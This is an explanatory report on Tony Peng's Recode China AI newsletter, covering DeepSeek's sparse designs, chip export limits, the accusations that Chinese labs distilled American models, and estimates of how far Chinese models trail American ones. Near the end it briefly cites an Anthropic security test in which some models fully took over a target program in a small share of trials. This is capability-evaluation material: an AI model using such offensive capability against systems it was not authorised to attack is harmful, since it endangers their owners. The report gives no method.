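# Tony Peng's Recode China AI: a newsletter on Chinese AI labs, models and policy

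## Who Tony Peng is and how the newsletter works

Recode China AI is Tony Peng's English-language newsletter explaining Chinese AI companies, their models and related policy to people who do not read Chinese. It appears on Substack, which emails writers' posts to subscribers. It mainly covers large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and write text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on these models.

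Peng reported on AI before he worked at Baidu, a Chinese search company that also builds it. In Reletter's *Recode China AI*, an entry in a newsletter directory, he describes himself as a former AI reporter and Baidu's former global head of communications. For Synced, a site that covers AI research, he wrote *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019) ("SOTA" means "state of the art"), about the cost of training XLNet, then a new language model, and others like it. The article included the complaint that only a few companies could run models of that size. Peng added that better algorithms, chips and engineering should bring the cost down, and quoted a Reddit user's example that reaching a set score on an image-recognition test had cost $2,000 at first and $40 a couple of years later. Much of his writing is still about who can afford large models and how fast the price falls.

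In March 2026 Reletter counted 187 issues of the newsletter. At one a week, that would take more than three and a half years, so Peng probably started in 2022 or earlier. In 2024 he was writing digests of several stories each under the label "Weekly China AI News", and he still wrote some in early 2025. One headline that February covered Apple's choice of Alibaba and Baidu as AI partners in China, the opening of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 model, and a tiny model that beat a far larger one at mathematics. By June he was devoting one whole post to ByteDance's AI business and another to how Huawei trains models on its own chips. His archive lists twelve posts from 20 January to 17 June 2025, roughly one a fortnight, though he calls the newsletter a weekly guide in its tagline.

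The essays of 2026 are longer than the digests and make more of an argument. *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026) covers the design, training and price of four new Chinese models in turn, then identifies three trends they share. The essays cover only what Peng thought worth an essay, whereas the digests covered most of the week's events. The newest issue in Reletter's list, on public anxiety about AI, dates from mid-March 2026, so his judgements predate most of what has happened in Chinese AI this year.

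### The companies, and what "open" means

Eight companies come up again and again.

- DeepSeek released the R1 model that turned the world's attention to Chinese AI in January 2025; its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer.
- Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud company, makes the Qwen models and a chatbot app of the same name.
- ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao.
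- Baidu makes the Ernie models and also has its own line of AI chips, Kunlunxin.
- Z.ai, which used to go by the name Zhipu, makes the GLM models and was China's first AI company of this kind to list on the stock market.
- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models and, by Peng's account, was seeking a valuation of $10 billion in February 2026.
- MiniMax makes language models as well as the consumer products Talkie and Hailuo Video.
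- Baichuan is another start-up from the first wave of Chinese language models.

Some of these companies are linked by investment. According to a timeline by MERICS, a German research institute on China, Alibaba had announced investments in MiniMax, Zhipu, Baichuan and Moonshot by March 2024, even though their models compete with its own Qwen. In the consumer market, KrASIA's *Four years after ChatGPT, Xiaohongshu’s AI restraint gives way to urgency* treats Doubao, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao as the typical apps of the big internet companies.

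Many of the models Peng covers are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and run the model on their own machines. Z.ai put GLM-5 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change it with very few conditions, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Developers can also train such a model further to make a new one, called a derivative. In Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026), Peng reports that Alibaba had opened nearly 400 Qwen models and outsiders had made more than 180,000 derivatives.

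Outsiders often do not get the training data or the full training code. Without those, they cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what went into it. "Open-source" is therefore a loose name for these releases, since in ordinary software it means that the source code is public. Peng uses "open-source" and "open-weight" interchangeably, sometimes in consecutive sentences, and when he calls a model open-source he generally means that it is open-weight.

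### How he sources a post

The Qwen essay shows how Peng combines press reports with his own sourcing. He wrote it within about a day of the news that Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Qwen, was stepping down. He starts from Lin's announcement on X, then relies on LatePost, a Chinese outlet he rates among the country's most reliable on technology, for the date of the resignation letter and the surprise among Alibaba's leaders. A source of his own told him that Lin had not yet left the company, but he concludes from an account of an internal staff meeting that Lin had little chance of coming back. He takes the possible reasons for the departure from several media reports and warns that nobody has confirmed any of them.

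Peng gives his own reading after the reporting, under the heading "My Two Cents". He argues that Qwen began as a side project and that its success raised Alibaba's expectations, until a research team devoted to open releases had to help sell cloud services and win users for an app.

The heading is useful because it marks what follows as opinion, but Peng doesn't fully separate opinion from fact. He gives his own verdict on Qwen's latest models earlier, in the section on causes, and introduces new facts in the opinion section. Part of his argument depends on a guess, worded as one, that the team's old targets "could be" download counts and numbers of derivative models. The unnamed source is harder to assess because Peng gives no hint of the person's position. Readers have only his word for that detail, though the essay would work without it.

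He bases his technical essays mostly on what the companies publish. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek's Next Move* (2026), which he first wrote for another newsletter, AI Supremacy, draws on DeepSeek's research papers, stories from Reuters, The Information and the *Financial Times*, and clues developers found in DeepSeek's public code.

Peng brings a fair amount of needed skepticism to companies' claims about themselves. When he reports that Qwen3.5-Plus costs about one-eighteenth as much as Google's Gemini 3 Pro at similar performance, he presents this as Alibaba's positioning rather than as fact. MiniMax announced that its M2.5 model completes 30% of all tasks in the company's daily operations and writes 80% of its new code. Peng calls this "a live claim about internal operations" and either the most confident or the most audacious statement of the season, but he does not try to check it.

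Peng ranks models using an outside index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But he doesn't mention, as the Hugging Face article on GLM-5 does, that the benchmark scores Z.ai published were its own, and that Z.ai had compared GLM-5 with Claude Opus 4.5 but not with the newer Opus 4.6.

### The Chinese voices he brings into English

Within ten weeks in early 2025, Peng devoted posts to four Chinese insiders (two founders, an investor and a scientist). The most valuable was probably his 27 January translation of Liang Wenfeng's first public interview, from May 2023. DeepSeek's app had just set off a worldwide fall in technology shares, and few people outside China knew of Liang. He had given only two media interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters story from that month. Another newsletter,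 ChinaTalk, had already translated the second as *Deepseek*, and Peng's translation supplied the missing one.

Cosmia Nebula has also translated the 2023 interview into English, and the translation gives Liang's argument at length. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) asked him why a hedge fund would build language models. Liang replied that the models were not directly related to finance. He wanted artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities, and thought language models were a necessary step towards it.

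DeepSeek would do research and leave applications to others. Liang said copying an existing model was cheap because the papers and code were public, but research was expensive because it took many experiments and comparisons. He found that venture capitalists wanted quick profits, so High-Flyer would provide the money. He planned to publish most of the results. He preferred recent graduates to experienced hires because he thought experienced people answer from habit, while beginners have to work the problem out.

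The interview also describes the money and chips behind DeepSeek, which contradict the story of a poor laboratory that came from nowhere. High-Flyer had put about 1 billion yuan into a computer with some 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and Liang dated the stockpile to 2021, well before ChatGPT. Yu cites a Chinese press estimate that no more than five companies in the country had over 10,000 such chips. Peng titled his translation "The Deep Roots of DeepSeek", which suggests that he chose the interview for this history.

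Parts of it are out of date. ChinaTalk wrote that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money, but in 2026 The Information reported that the company had closed its first funding round and was seeking another $7.4 billion. Liang has been more consistent on openness. In May 2026 he told investors why he thinks open-source models can help businesses, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*.

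A week before the Liang translation, Peng had written up MiniMax chief executive Yan Junjie's argument that more users do not necessarily lead to better AI models. Yan was challenging an assumption from the mobile internet, where each new user of a feed or a map gives the company data that improve the product for everyone. The argument is surprising from Yan, since a profile in the AI newsletter Turing Post describes MiniMax as a company that expects to reach general intelligence through consumer use on a massive scale. But it bears on much of what Peng has reported since. Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan promoting its Qwen app over the 2026 Chinese New Year and still did not match Doubao. If Yan is right, even a successful campaign would have brought in more users without improving the model. Peng adds that a growing app diverts computing power from research to answering users, which could make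 the model worse.

The investor was Allen Zhu Xiaohu, an early backer of the social app RedNote and the ride-hailing company Didi. In February 2025 Peng described him as outspoken and "almost convinced" by DeepSeek, and used Zhu's comparison of DeepSeek to "the Android of the AI era" in the headline. Most of the world's phone makers build on Android, a free operating system, so the comparison implies that other companies would build their products on DeepSeek. Zhu's view is more informative than an enthusiast's because he had reasons to doubt DeepSeek.

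By contrast, the prominent computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu warned at the ZGC Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, that China's AI looked vibrant but was fundamentally chaotic, and that the country's current account of it suffered from "cognitive bias". Peng published this on 31 March 2025, about two months into the excitement over DeepSeek, which suggests that he does not write only to promote Chinese AI. All four men build, fund or study models, though, and none of them speaks as a regulator or an ordinary user.

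### Baidu as employer and as subject

Peng's time at Baidu ought to help him, because someone who has run a large company's communications knows how it stages a launch and handles bad news. That knowledge shows when he reads the Alibaba staff meeting as "essentially damage control" and when he notices that Chinese laboratories now design their demonstrations, charts and English-language posts for readers abroad. Former colleagues may also give him information, though nothing in the Qwen essay connects his unnamed source with Baidu.

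Peng's past at Baidu is also a conflict of interest, because Baidu competes with nearly every company he covers. He might go easy on Baidu out of loyalty, or be hard on its rivals, and a reader could not easily tell.

His posts show little sign of either. Baidu appears in one of the twelve headlines from the first half of 2025, about Apple and ERNIE 4.5. Apple's choice of partners was real news, and The Information has since reported that China's internet regulator approved Apple's AI services with Alibaba and Baidu behind them. None of the four models featured in his February 2026 essay is Baidu's. He mentions its chips as one of several Chinese makes that can run GLM-5, and lists ERNIE 5.0 among the models that handle images as well as text. He also notes that the much younger Z.ai was approaching Baidu's market value, an unflattering comparison for Baidu. A few weeks later, he listed Alibaba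 and ByteDance as the technology giants with frontier models and left Baidu out. He doesn't disparage Baidu's competitors either, and in the Qwen essay he credits Lin with building the world's most influential open-source series of language models.

Peng shows no visible favour to Baidu. His omissions are harder to judge, because the essay form lets him leave the company out without explanation. He may think its models have fallen behind, or he may prefer not to criticise former colleagues.

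He discloses the job in his profile but gives no dates, so a reader of an older issue cannot tell whether he was working for Baidu when he wrote it. The February 2026 essay does not repeat the disclosure where it mentions Baidu. Others who cite him also tend to leave the job out. StratNews Global's *China: AI Anxiety Reflects The Perils Of Breakneck Tech Growth* introduces him as a former AI reporter and close watcher of China's tech scene, without mentioning Baidu.

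## How he explains DeepSeek's progress under chip limits

Peng attributes DeepSeek's progress to its engineers finding ways to use less of the model at a time. In March 2026, he wrote in Recode China AI that this approach, called sparsity, had been the principle behind DeepSeek's designs since its first mixture-of-experts model. He thinks it is the most straightforward way for the company to make its models more capable while it is short of chips, processing power and memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory).

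American export controls cause much of that shortage. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip, and in January 2025 it tightened the rules for factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers. None of the twelve headlines Peng published between January and June 2025 is about those rules. He mostly takes the shortage as given and writes about how engineers cope with it.

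### Where the savings come from

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the computation on each token happens in two parts of the model. Attention relates the token to the ones before it, and a feed-forward network processes the result. DeepSeek first changed the feed-forward network, splitting it into many small networks called "experts". A router sends each token to only a few of them.

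By Peng's count, the first version, DeepSeekMoE, had 64 specialised experts and sent each token to the six most relevant, or 9.4% of them. That share fell most with V2, which had 160 experts and still used six, or 3.75%. V3 used eight of 256, or 3.1%. Each version also had one or two shared experts that processed every token, and counting them raises V3's share to 3.5%.

This saves computation but not storage. The next token may need different experts, so the machine has to keep all of them ready. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters on any one token, but the whole model is 865 gigabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *DeepSeek V4*. Peng lists compute and memory together as constraints, but a method can relieve one without relieving the other.

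For attention, a model keeps two sets of numbers in memory, the keys and values, for every earlier token so that it does not have to recompute them for each new one. This KV cache grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek's V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, which stores the keys and values in compressed form, so the chip has less data to move.

DeepSeek next tried to reduce the computation in attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, from 2025, adds a small indexer that scores the earlier tokens for relevance, and the model attends only to the top 2,048. DeepSeek first trains the model with full attention, then trains the indexer to predict which tokens full attention would focus on.

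In a text of 100,000 tokens, 2,048 tokens is about 2%, but total computation falls by much less than 98% because the indexer still has to score every earlier token and the feed-forward network runs as before. Z.ai borrowed the mechanism for GLM-5, and Peng reports in Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026) that it cut the computation for long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

Peng mistakenly writes that the computation needed for attention grows "exponentially" with the length of the text. It grows quadratically, as DeepSeek states in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation. If the growth were exponential, the computation would double each time some fixed number of tokens was added, and long texts would be impossible to process. Peng got this right in his February essay, so this is a slip of wording.

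Peng expected V4 to add two more ideas from recent DeepSeek papers. The first, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, concerns how information passes between layers. An ordinary deep network adds each layer's input to its output, y = F(x) + x, so that a signal can skip past a layer. In 2024 ByteDance researchers proposed hyper-connections, which run several parallel streams through the model and let them mix. DeepSeek writes the step from one layer to the next as

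X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l))

where X(l) holds the streams entering layer l, F is the layer itself, A combines the streams into its input, C feeds its output back, and B mixes the streams with each other. With many layers, DeepSeek found, training often became unstable. Its fix is to allow no negative entries in B and to make every row and column add up to 1. Mixing can then redistribute the signal but not amplify it. Multiplying such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the guarantee holds through any number of layers.

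Peng compares this to a highway where cars change lanes while the total traffic stays constant, which describes B well. He is less accurate when he says the method places the model's whole "parameter space" on a geometric surface, since that constraint applies only to B. Hyper-connections are also hard to count as sparsity, because they add pathways. Peng suggests that stable connections would help the sparse parts work together, but he offers no evidence.

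Engram, a lookup table for common phrases, fits his thesis better. In Peng's example, an ordinary model has to work out each time that "New York City" names one place, whereas Engram retrieves the fact. Retrieval takes the same time however large the table is. The table can sit in a computer's ordinary memory instead of the scarce memory on the AI chip. Peng reports that moving a table of 100 billion parameters to ordinary memory added less than 3% overhead. Too much reliance on lookup would make a model brittle, so DeepSeek also worked out how to divide parameters between the table and the experts.

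### How far the idea has spread

In February 2026 Peng called sparsity "the new default". The first three rows below are his figures for the models he was then reviewing. DeepSeek published the figures for V4, and Fortune (2026) reported those for the two large models of the summer. zartbot (2026) explains in *DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash* that the model uses only half its layers to read a prompt, so it needs 8 billion active parameters for reading and 16 billion for writing.

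| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |
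| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8–16 billion | 1.4–2.9% |

Peng was right about the default. Sparse attention has spread too, though not always in DeepSeek's form. GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's attention design unchanged, while most layers of Qwen3.5-Plus use a running summary of the earlier text instead of the full text. Peng reports that Qwen3.5-Plus generates text 8.6 times as fast as Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-Max at 32,000 tokens of context, and 19 times as fast at 256,000.

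But Moonshot seems to have used the savings from sparsity to build a bigger model rather than to get by on less computing. Its Kimi K3 activates more than three times as many parameters per token as K2.5 did.

### R1 and the distillation dispute

DeepSeek became well known in China in May 2024, when V2's price of one yuan per million tokens started a price war. In his 2026 essay, Peng treats V2 purely as engineering. He began covering R1 on 23 January 2025, three days after its release, with a headline that paired it with Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 as two Chinese models closing in on OpenAI's o1. The pairing looks shrewd now, since DeepSeek turned out to be one of several strong Chinese labs. By 27 February his headline was "China's ChatGPT Moment", with a figure of 100 million downloads in the subtitle.

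In April 2025 Peng presented a new training method as a preview of "DeepSeek-R2", a model that still does not appear in DeepSeek's list of releases. He makes a second mistake in his summary of the rest of that year, where he writes that DeepSeek-Math-V2 won the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. DeepSeek-Math-V2 is a mathematics model, and its gold-medal-level scores came on mathematical problems. Peng seems to have confused it with Speciale, a variant of V3.2 that reached gold level on the informatics problems.

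Others attribute DeepSeek's progress to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In January 2025 David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*). Peng took up the claim within days, in a 2 February post whose subtitle refers to DeepSeek's "potential use" of OpenAI outputs without taking a side.

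A year later, in a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had kept taking from ChatGPT throughout the past year, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think-tank FDD. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fake accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. *AI Distillation Explained* (Bouchard, 2026) gives these figures.

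Peng's March essay covers all this in three sentences. He reports the two accusations and adds that they drew a backlash, because OpenAI, Anthropic and most of their peers are themselves being sued over copyright and training data. Those lawsuits have no bearing on whether DeepSeek did it, though they may make the accusers hypocrites, and he leaves out the numbers a reader would need to judge the accusations. This is the weakest part of the essay. If DeepSeek learned from American models, then some of the progress he attributes to its designs came from those models.

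Distillation can't replace his explanation, though, because answers from Claude could save DeepSeek work in training but would not make each token cheaper to produce. The technique is also not suspicious in itself. For V4, DeepSeek describes training separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilling them into one.

In September 2026, Anthropic made a new accusation that three Chinese labs had routed millions of user queries through Claude to collect training data. *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026) reports the accusation, Washington's support and Beijing's denial, but gives no view. Peng says an AI agent mostly drafts the weekly digest this post belongs to, and he then checks and edits it.

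### Training on Huawei's chips

Peng has reported one success and one failure in training large models on Chinese chips. The success was Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters that Huawei trained on more than 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. Peng wrote about it in June 2025, and in his headline he put it in the same class as R1. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) explains that Huawei simulated many possible designs to find one that suited the chips, avoiding a long series of expensive trials.

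Olcott and Wu (2025) reported in the *Financial Times* story *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Huawei's Ascend chips after R1, but that DeepSeek could not train its next model on them. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still had no successful run, according to *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips*, a SemiWiki forum summary of the same story. Peng repeats the reported causes: unstable hardware, slow connections between chips and immature software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference, which means running a finished model.

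Peng presents this as an alternative to reports that Liang Wenfeng delayed the model because he was dissatisfied with it. Both explanations may be true. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) translates a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr about a serious training failure in mid-2025, when DeepSeek was adapting to new chips and its staff disagreed about the direction of training.

Peng also repeats the claim of government pressure, which looks weaker. In Analyse Podcast's *How to Actually Read the China's AI Ecosystem with Jing Yang* (2026), Yang, The Information's Asia bureau chief, calls the assumption that Beijing ordered DeepSeek's work with Huawei the opposite of the truth. She says DeepSeek chose Huawei's chips before Huawei knew about it.

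Peng does not ask why Huawei succeeded where DeepSeek failed. A likely reason is that Huawei designed its model around the chip, while DeepSeek was switching from Nvidia. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, a later Tom's Hardware article, describes a small advance for Ascend, the post-training of V4-Pro with at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes far less computing than the initial training, so this does not show that Ascend chips could have produced V4.

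### Whether efficiency makes up for the shortage

In his March essay, Peng lists the ideas that V3 and R1 "upended", including the idea that chip shortages were widening the gap between the United States and China. ChinaTalk thinks this idea was right all along, and expects Chinese models to fall further behind for lack of compute.

DeepSeek's own notices support ChinaTalk. When it launched V4, the company told customers that a shortage of high-end compute was limiting V4-Pro's service, and that the price should fall once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume later in the year. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, which ChinaTalk equates with one week of American chip production, adjusted for quality.

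According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. Epoch expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows, while Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of that memory rises from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying these figures gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled and some rented in data centres abroad, so the ratio overstates their disadvantage.

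DeepSeek's efficiency gains are far too small to close a gap like that. DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 did, a nearly fourfold saving. But Peng wrote in February that agents can consume 10 to 100 times as many tokens as ordinary queries. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American labs can apply the same savings to many more chips.

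The best evidence for Peng's view came in September 2026 with V4.1-Flash. Its KV cache takes 890 bytes per token, according to a write-up on PyTorchKR (2026), a forum for Korean developers. A million-token text therefore needs less than one gigabyte of cache, while DeepSeek's first model of 2023 would have needed about 390 gigabytes.

DeepSeek then announced that it would retire V4-Pro and send its traffic to V4.1-Flash, a model a third of the size. It said the smaller model did better in tests but, as PyTorchKR points out, published no supporting data. V4.1-Flash may be better, or DeepSeek may have lacked the chips to serve V4-Pro. Either way, it switched to a smaller and sparser model, as one would expect from Peng's thesis.

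### The V4 forecast against the result

Peng's March essay was also a forecast. He expected V4 that same week, and DeepSeek released it on 24 April, about seven weeks later.

He was right about attention and hyper-connections. V4 has both, although DeepSeek changed the attention more than he expected. V4 merges each group of neighbouring tokens into one entry before the indexer chooses among the entries. To save memory, some layers compress the text much more heavily and then attend to all of the compressed text rather than a selection.

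Peng's prediction about Engram proved wrong in April. He had seen references to it in DeepSeek's public code and took them to mean the new model would rely on it heavily. DeepSeek's list of V4's main architectural upgrades includes hyper-connections, the new attention and a different training algorithm, but not Engram. Engram appeared in September, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), so he had probably read the code correctly but picked the wrong release.

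Peng's forecast that V4 would be multimodal, handling images and video as well as text, also failed at first, as V4 handled only text. He took the forecast from the *Financial Times*, which had expected V4 to generate pictures and video, and supported it with DeepSeek's research on reading documents as images. 36Kr's sources said that DeepSeek had put off training for image generation because it was short of compute and cash, which suggests that Peng gave too little weight to the limits his essay was about. DeepSeek (2026) dates its first experimental vision version of V4 to 21 August. V4.1-Flash also accepts images but produces only text.

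Peng reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei and Cambricon early access to V4, but not Nvidia or AMD. ChinaTalk later confirmed that the two American firms had no early access. But Peng also found signs in the code of tuning for Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, and ChinaTalk concludes that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, probably older ones. DeepSeek reports that its method for running experts in parallel sped up ordinary use by 1.5 to 1.73 times in tests on both Nvidia and Huawei's Ascend hardware.

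He also passed on reports that V4 might beat Claude and ChatGPT at long coding tasks. DeepSeek said V4 was slightly worse than the leading closed models at agent work. He was right in his more cautious expectation that V4 would be among the best open models.

Peng's best prediction was that a second "DeepSeek moment" like that of early 2025 was "nearly impossible". Weijin's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% on the day V4 came out, after falling 17% in a day over R1. Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) reports that V4 "landed flat" and did not clearly beat its Chinese rivals. Peng had correctly explained in advance that DeepSeek no longer stood out because R1 had spurred those rivals on.

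V4 did have an effect later, through its price. By August DeepSeek was charging about 28 cents for output that cost $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). The article also describes a full-scale price war in July and gives Kimi K3 as an example of the Chinese models behind it, so DeepSeek was not solely responsible.

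## How close he thinks Chinese labs are, and whether they will stay open

In the subtitle of his essay on the February 2026 releases, Peng wrote that Chinese labs stay within three months of the top American models. The subtitle also compares GLM-5 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Qwen3.5 with Google's Gemini 3.0. He doesn't calculate the three-month figure in the essay, so readers have to judge it from what he says about the models.

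### Four models in one month

Almost every leading Chinese lab except DeepSeek released its best model in the weeks before Chinese New Year, which fell on 17 February. Peng reviews the four open-weight models he thought deserved the most attention, but doesn't discuss their safety. He takes the ranks below from the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests into one score.

| Model | Rank among open models | What Peng picks out | Training for agent work |
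|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 1st | Long software tasks | Asynchronous reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 2nd | Web design and web research | Agent Swarm |
| Qwen3.5-Plus (Alibaba) | 3rd | Learning text and images together | Not described |
| M2.5 (MiniMax) | Not given | Word, Excel and PowerPoint files | Forge, also asynchronous |

A model's rank among open models doesn't measure how far it is behind the closed American ones. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that GLM-5 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on the same index. But in a coding contest where people compare two models' work, GLM-5 was rated 1449 and Opus 4.6 was rated 1567. Under the usual Elo formula, that 118-point gap means people would prefer Opus about two times in three.

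Peng is on firmer ground with price. On Alibaba's cloud in mainland China, Qwen3.5-Plus cost 0.8 yuan (about 12 cents) per million tokens read and 4.8 yuan per million written. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, it cost 40 cents and $2.40. Suppose an agent reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million while repairing a program:

- Mainland price: 10 × 0.8 + 1 × 4.8 = 12.8 yuan, or about $1.92 at Peng's exchange rate.
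- OpenRouter price: 10 × $0.40 + 1 × $2.40 = $6.40.

The OpenRouter customer pays about 3.3 times the mainland price, whatever the mix of input and output tokens. Alibaba claims that the model costs one-eighteenth as much as Gemini 3 Pro. It probably used its mainland price, in which case the OpenRouter price is between a fifth and a sixth of Gemini's. That is still cheap, but Peng prints both the mainland and OpenRouter prices without pointing out the difference.

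He thinks the new models differ from the previous generation mainly in how their makers trained them for agent work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the trainer adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. In the ordinary, synchronous method, the trainer waits for a whole batch of attempts to finish before adjusting the model. Agents' tasks vary widely in length, so expensive chips sit idle until the slowest attempt ends.

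Z.ai's asynchronous system updates the model as soon as the quick tasks finish and lets the slow ones keep running. The trouble is that an older version of the model began those slow attempts, and learning from stale attempts can destabilise training. One remedy is importance sampling, which weights each step of an attempt by the ratio

r = (its probability under the current model) / (its probability under the model that produced it)

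A step that the current model would rarely take counts for less. Z.ai guards against ratios that are too high or too low and filters out some stale data. MiniMax's Forge also separates attempts from training and uses more than 200,000 practice environments.

Moonshot tried to make agents faster by having them work in parallel. In its Agent Swarm, an orchestrator splits up a job and decides when to start sub-agents on the parts. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator, because if the sub-agents were learning too, it would be hard to tell whether a good result came from the orchestrator's plan or the sub-agents' work. Peng reports that the swarm cuts waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with agents working in sequence, and does the tasks better.

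All this is good evidence that Chinese labs do original research. It is weaker evidence that they trail American labs by only three months, because American labs publish little about how they train agents and may have solved the same problems much earlier.

Peng's last piece of evidence is that Moonshot's overseas revenue from its API, the paid service through which programs call a model, had quadrupled since November 2025. He calls such signs "modest but real", which seems right, because Moonshot gave no starting figure. In The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI?* (2025), he had already predicted that Moonshot's K2 could soon take business from Anthropic, which had just barred sales to Chinese companies. He said Chinese developers liked Anthropic's models for building agents and had no comparable alternative until K2.

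### Three months or seven

The Decoder's *Chinese AI lab Zhipu releases GLM-5 under MIT license* cites a Stanford analysis that found Chinese models were typically about seven months behind, more than twice Peng's figure. Peng's number probably comes from the release of Z.ai's GLM-5, roughly three months after the latest American flagships. But GLM-5 was still slightly behind Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, scoring 77.8% against 80.9%.

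The release of DeepSeek V4 in April prompted more estimates of the American lead. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire, a specialist in China and technology, puts it at roughly seven months and says it may be growing because American companies use AI to develop their next models. He also quotes DeepSeek's admission that V4 trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The US government's testing centre estimated the gap at about eight months.

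People disagree partly because they measured at different times. In February, Peng compared the new Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. In April, DeepSeek reported that V4's reasoning and agent skills were level with those of Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The American models in the comparison were the same two months later, so Peng's method would by then have given a gap of about five months. Three months was a fair estimate when GLM-5 was released, but Peng couldn't know that the gap would "stay within" it.

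A model can do well on a benchmark and still disappoint in daily use, and The Decoder warns that this happens more with open models.

In mid-2026 the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was as good as the "currently available" models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CTech. That excluded Anthropic's stronger Fable and Mythos models, which Washington was restricting at the time. Peng's comparison also leaves out any models that American labs had not released.

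Anthropic's security researchers provide a rare comparison with one of those restricted models, Claude Mythos Preview. In their test, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who logs model releases on his weblog, GLM-5.3 fully took over a target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Willison quoted the result in late September, which suggests a lag of about five months on this one skill.

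Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, said on a panel in January 2026 that China had less than a 20% chance of winning the AI race. His view is compatible with Peng's, though it sounds much gloomier, because Chinese labs could stay three months behind for years and never win. Peng called the outcome uncertain.

Michael Horowitz, another of the Council's fellows, thinks observers should focus on the race to get AI into use rather than on the gap in performance. He thinks a cheap, open second-best model can do very well in that race. Peng's interest in prices and overseas customers fits this view better than it fits his own subtitle.

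### From weeks to months again

Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggested that the gap was even shorter than three months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports that in July 2026 it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see. It also placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on a broader ranking of text answers, and cost 40% less. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, analysts told Shen that the gap was down to "a matter of weeks".

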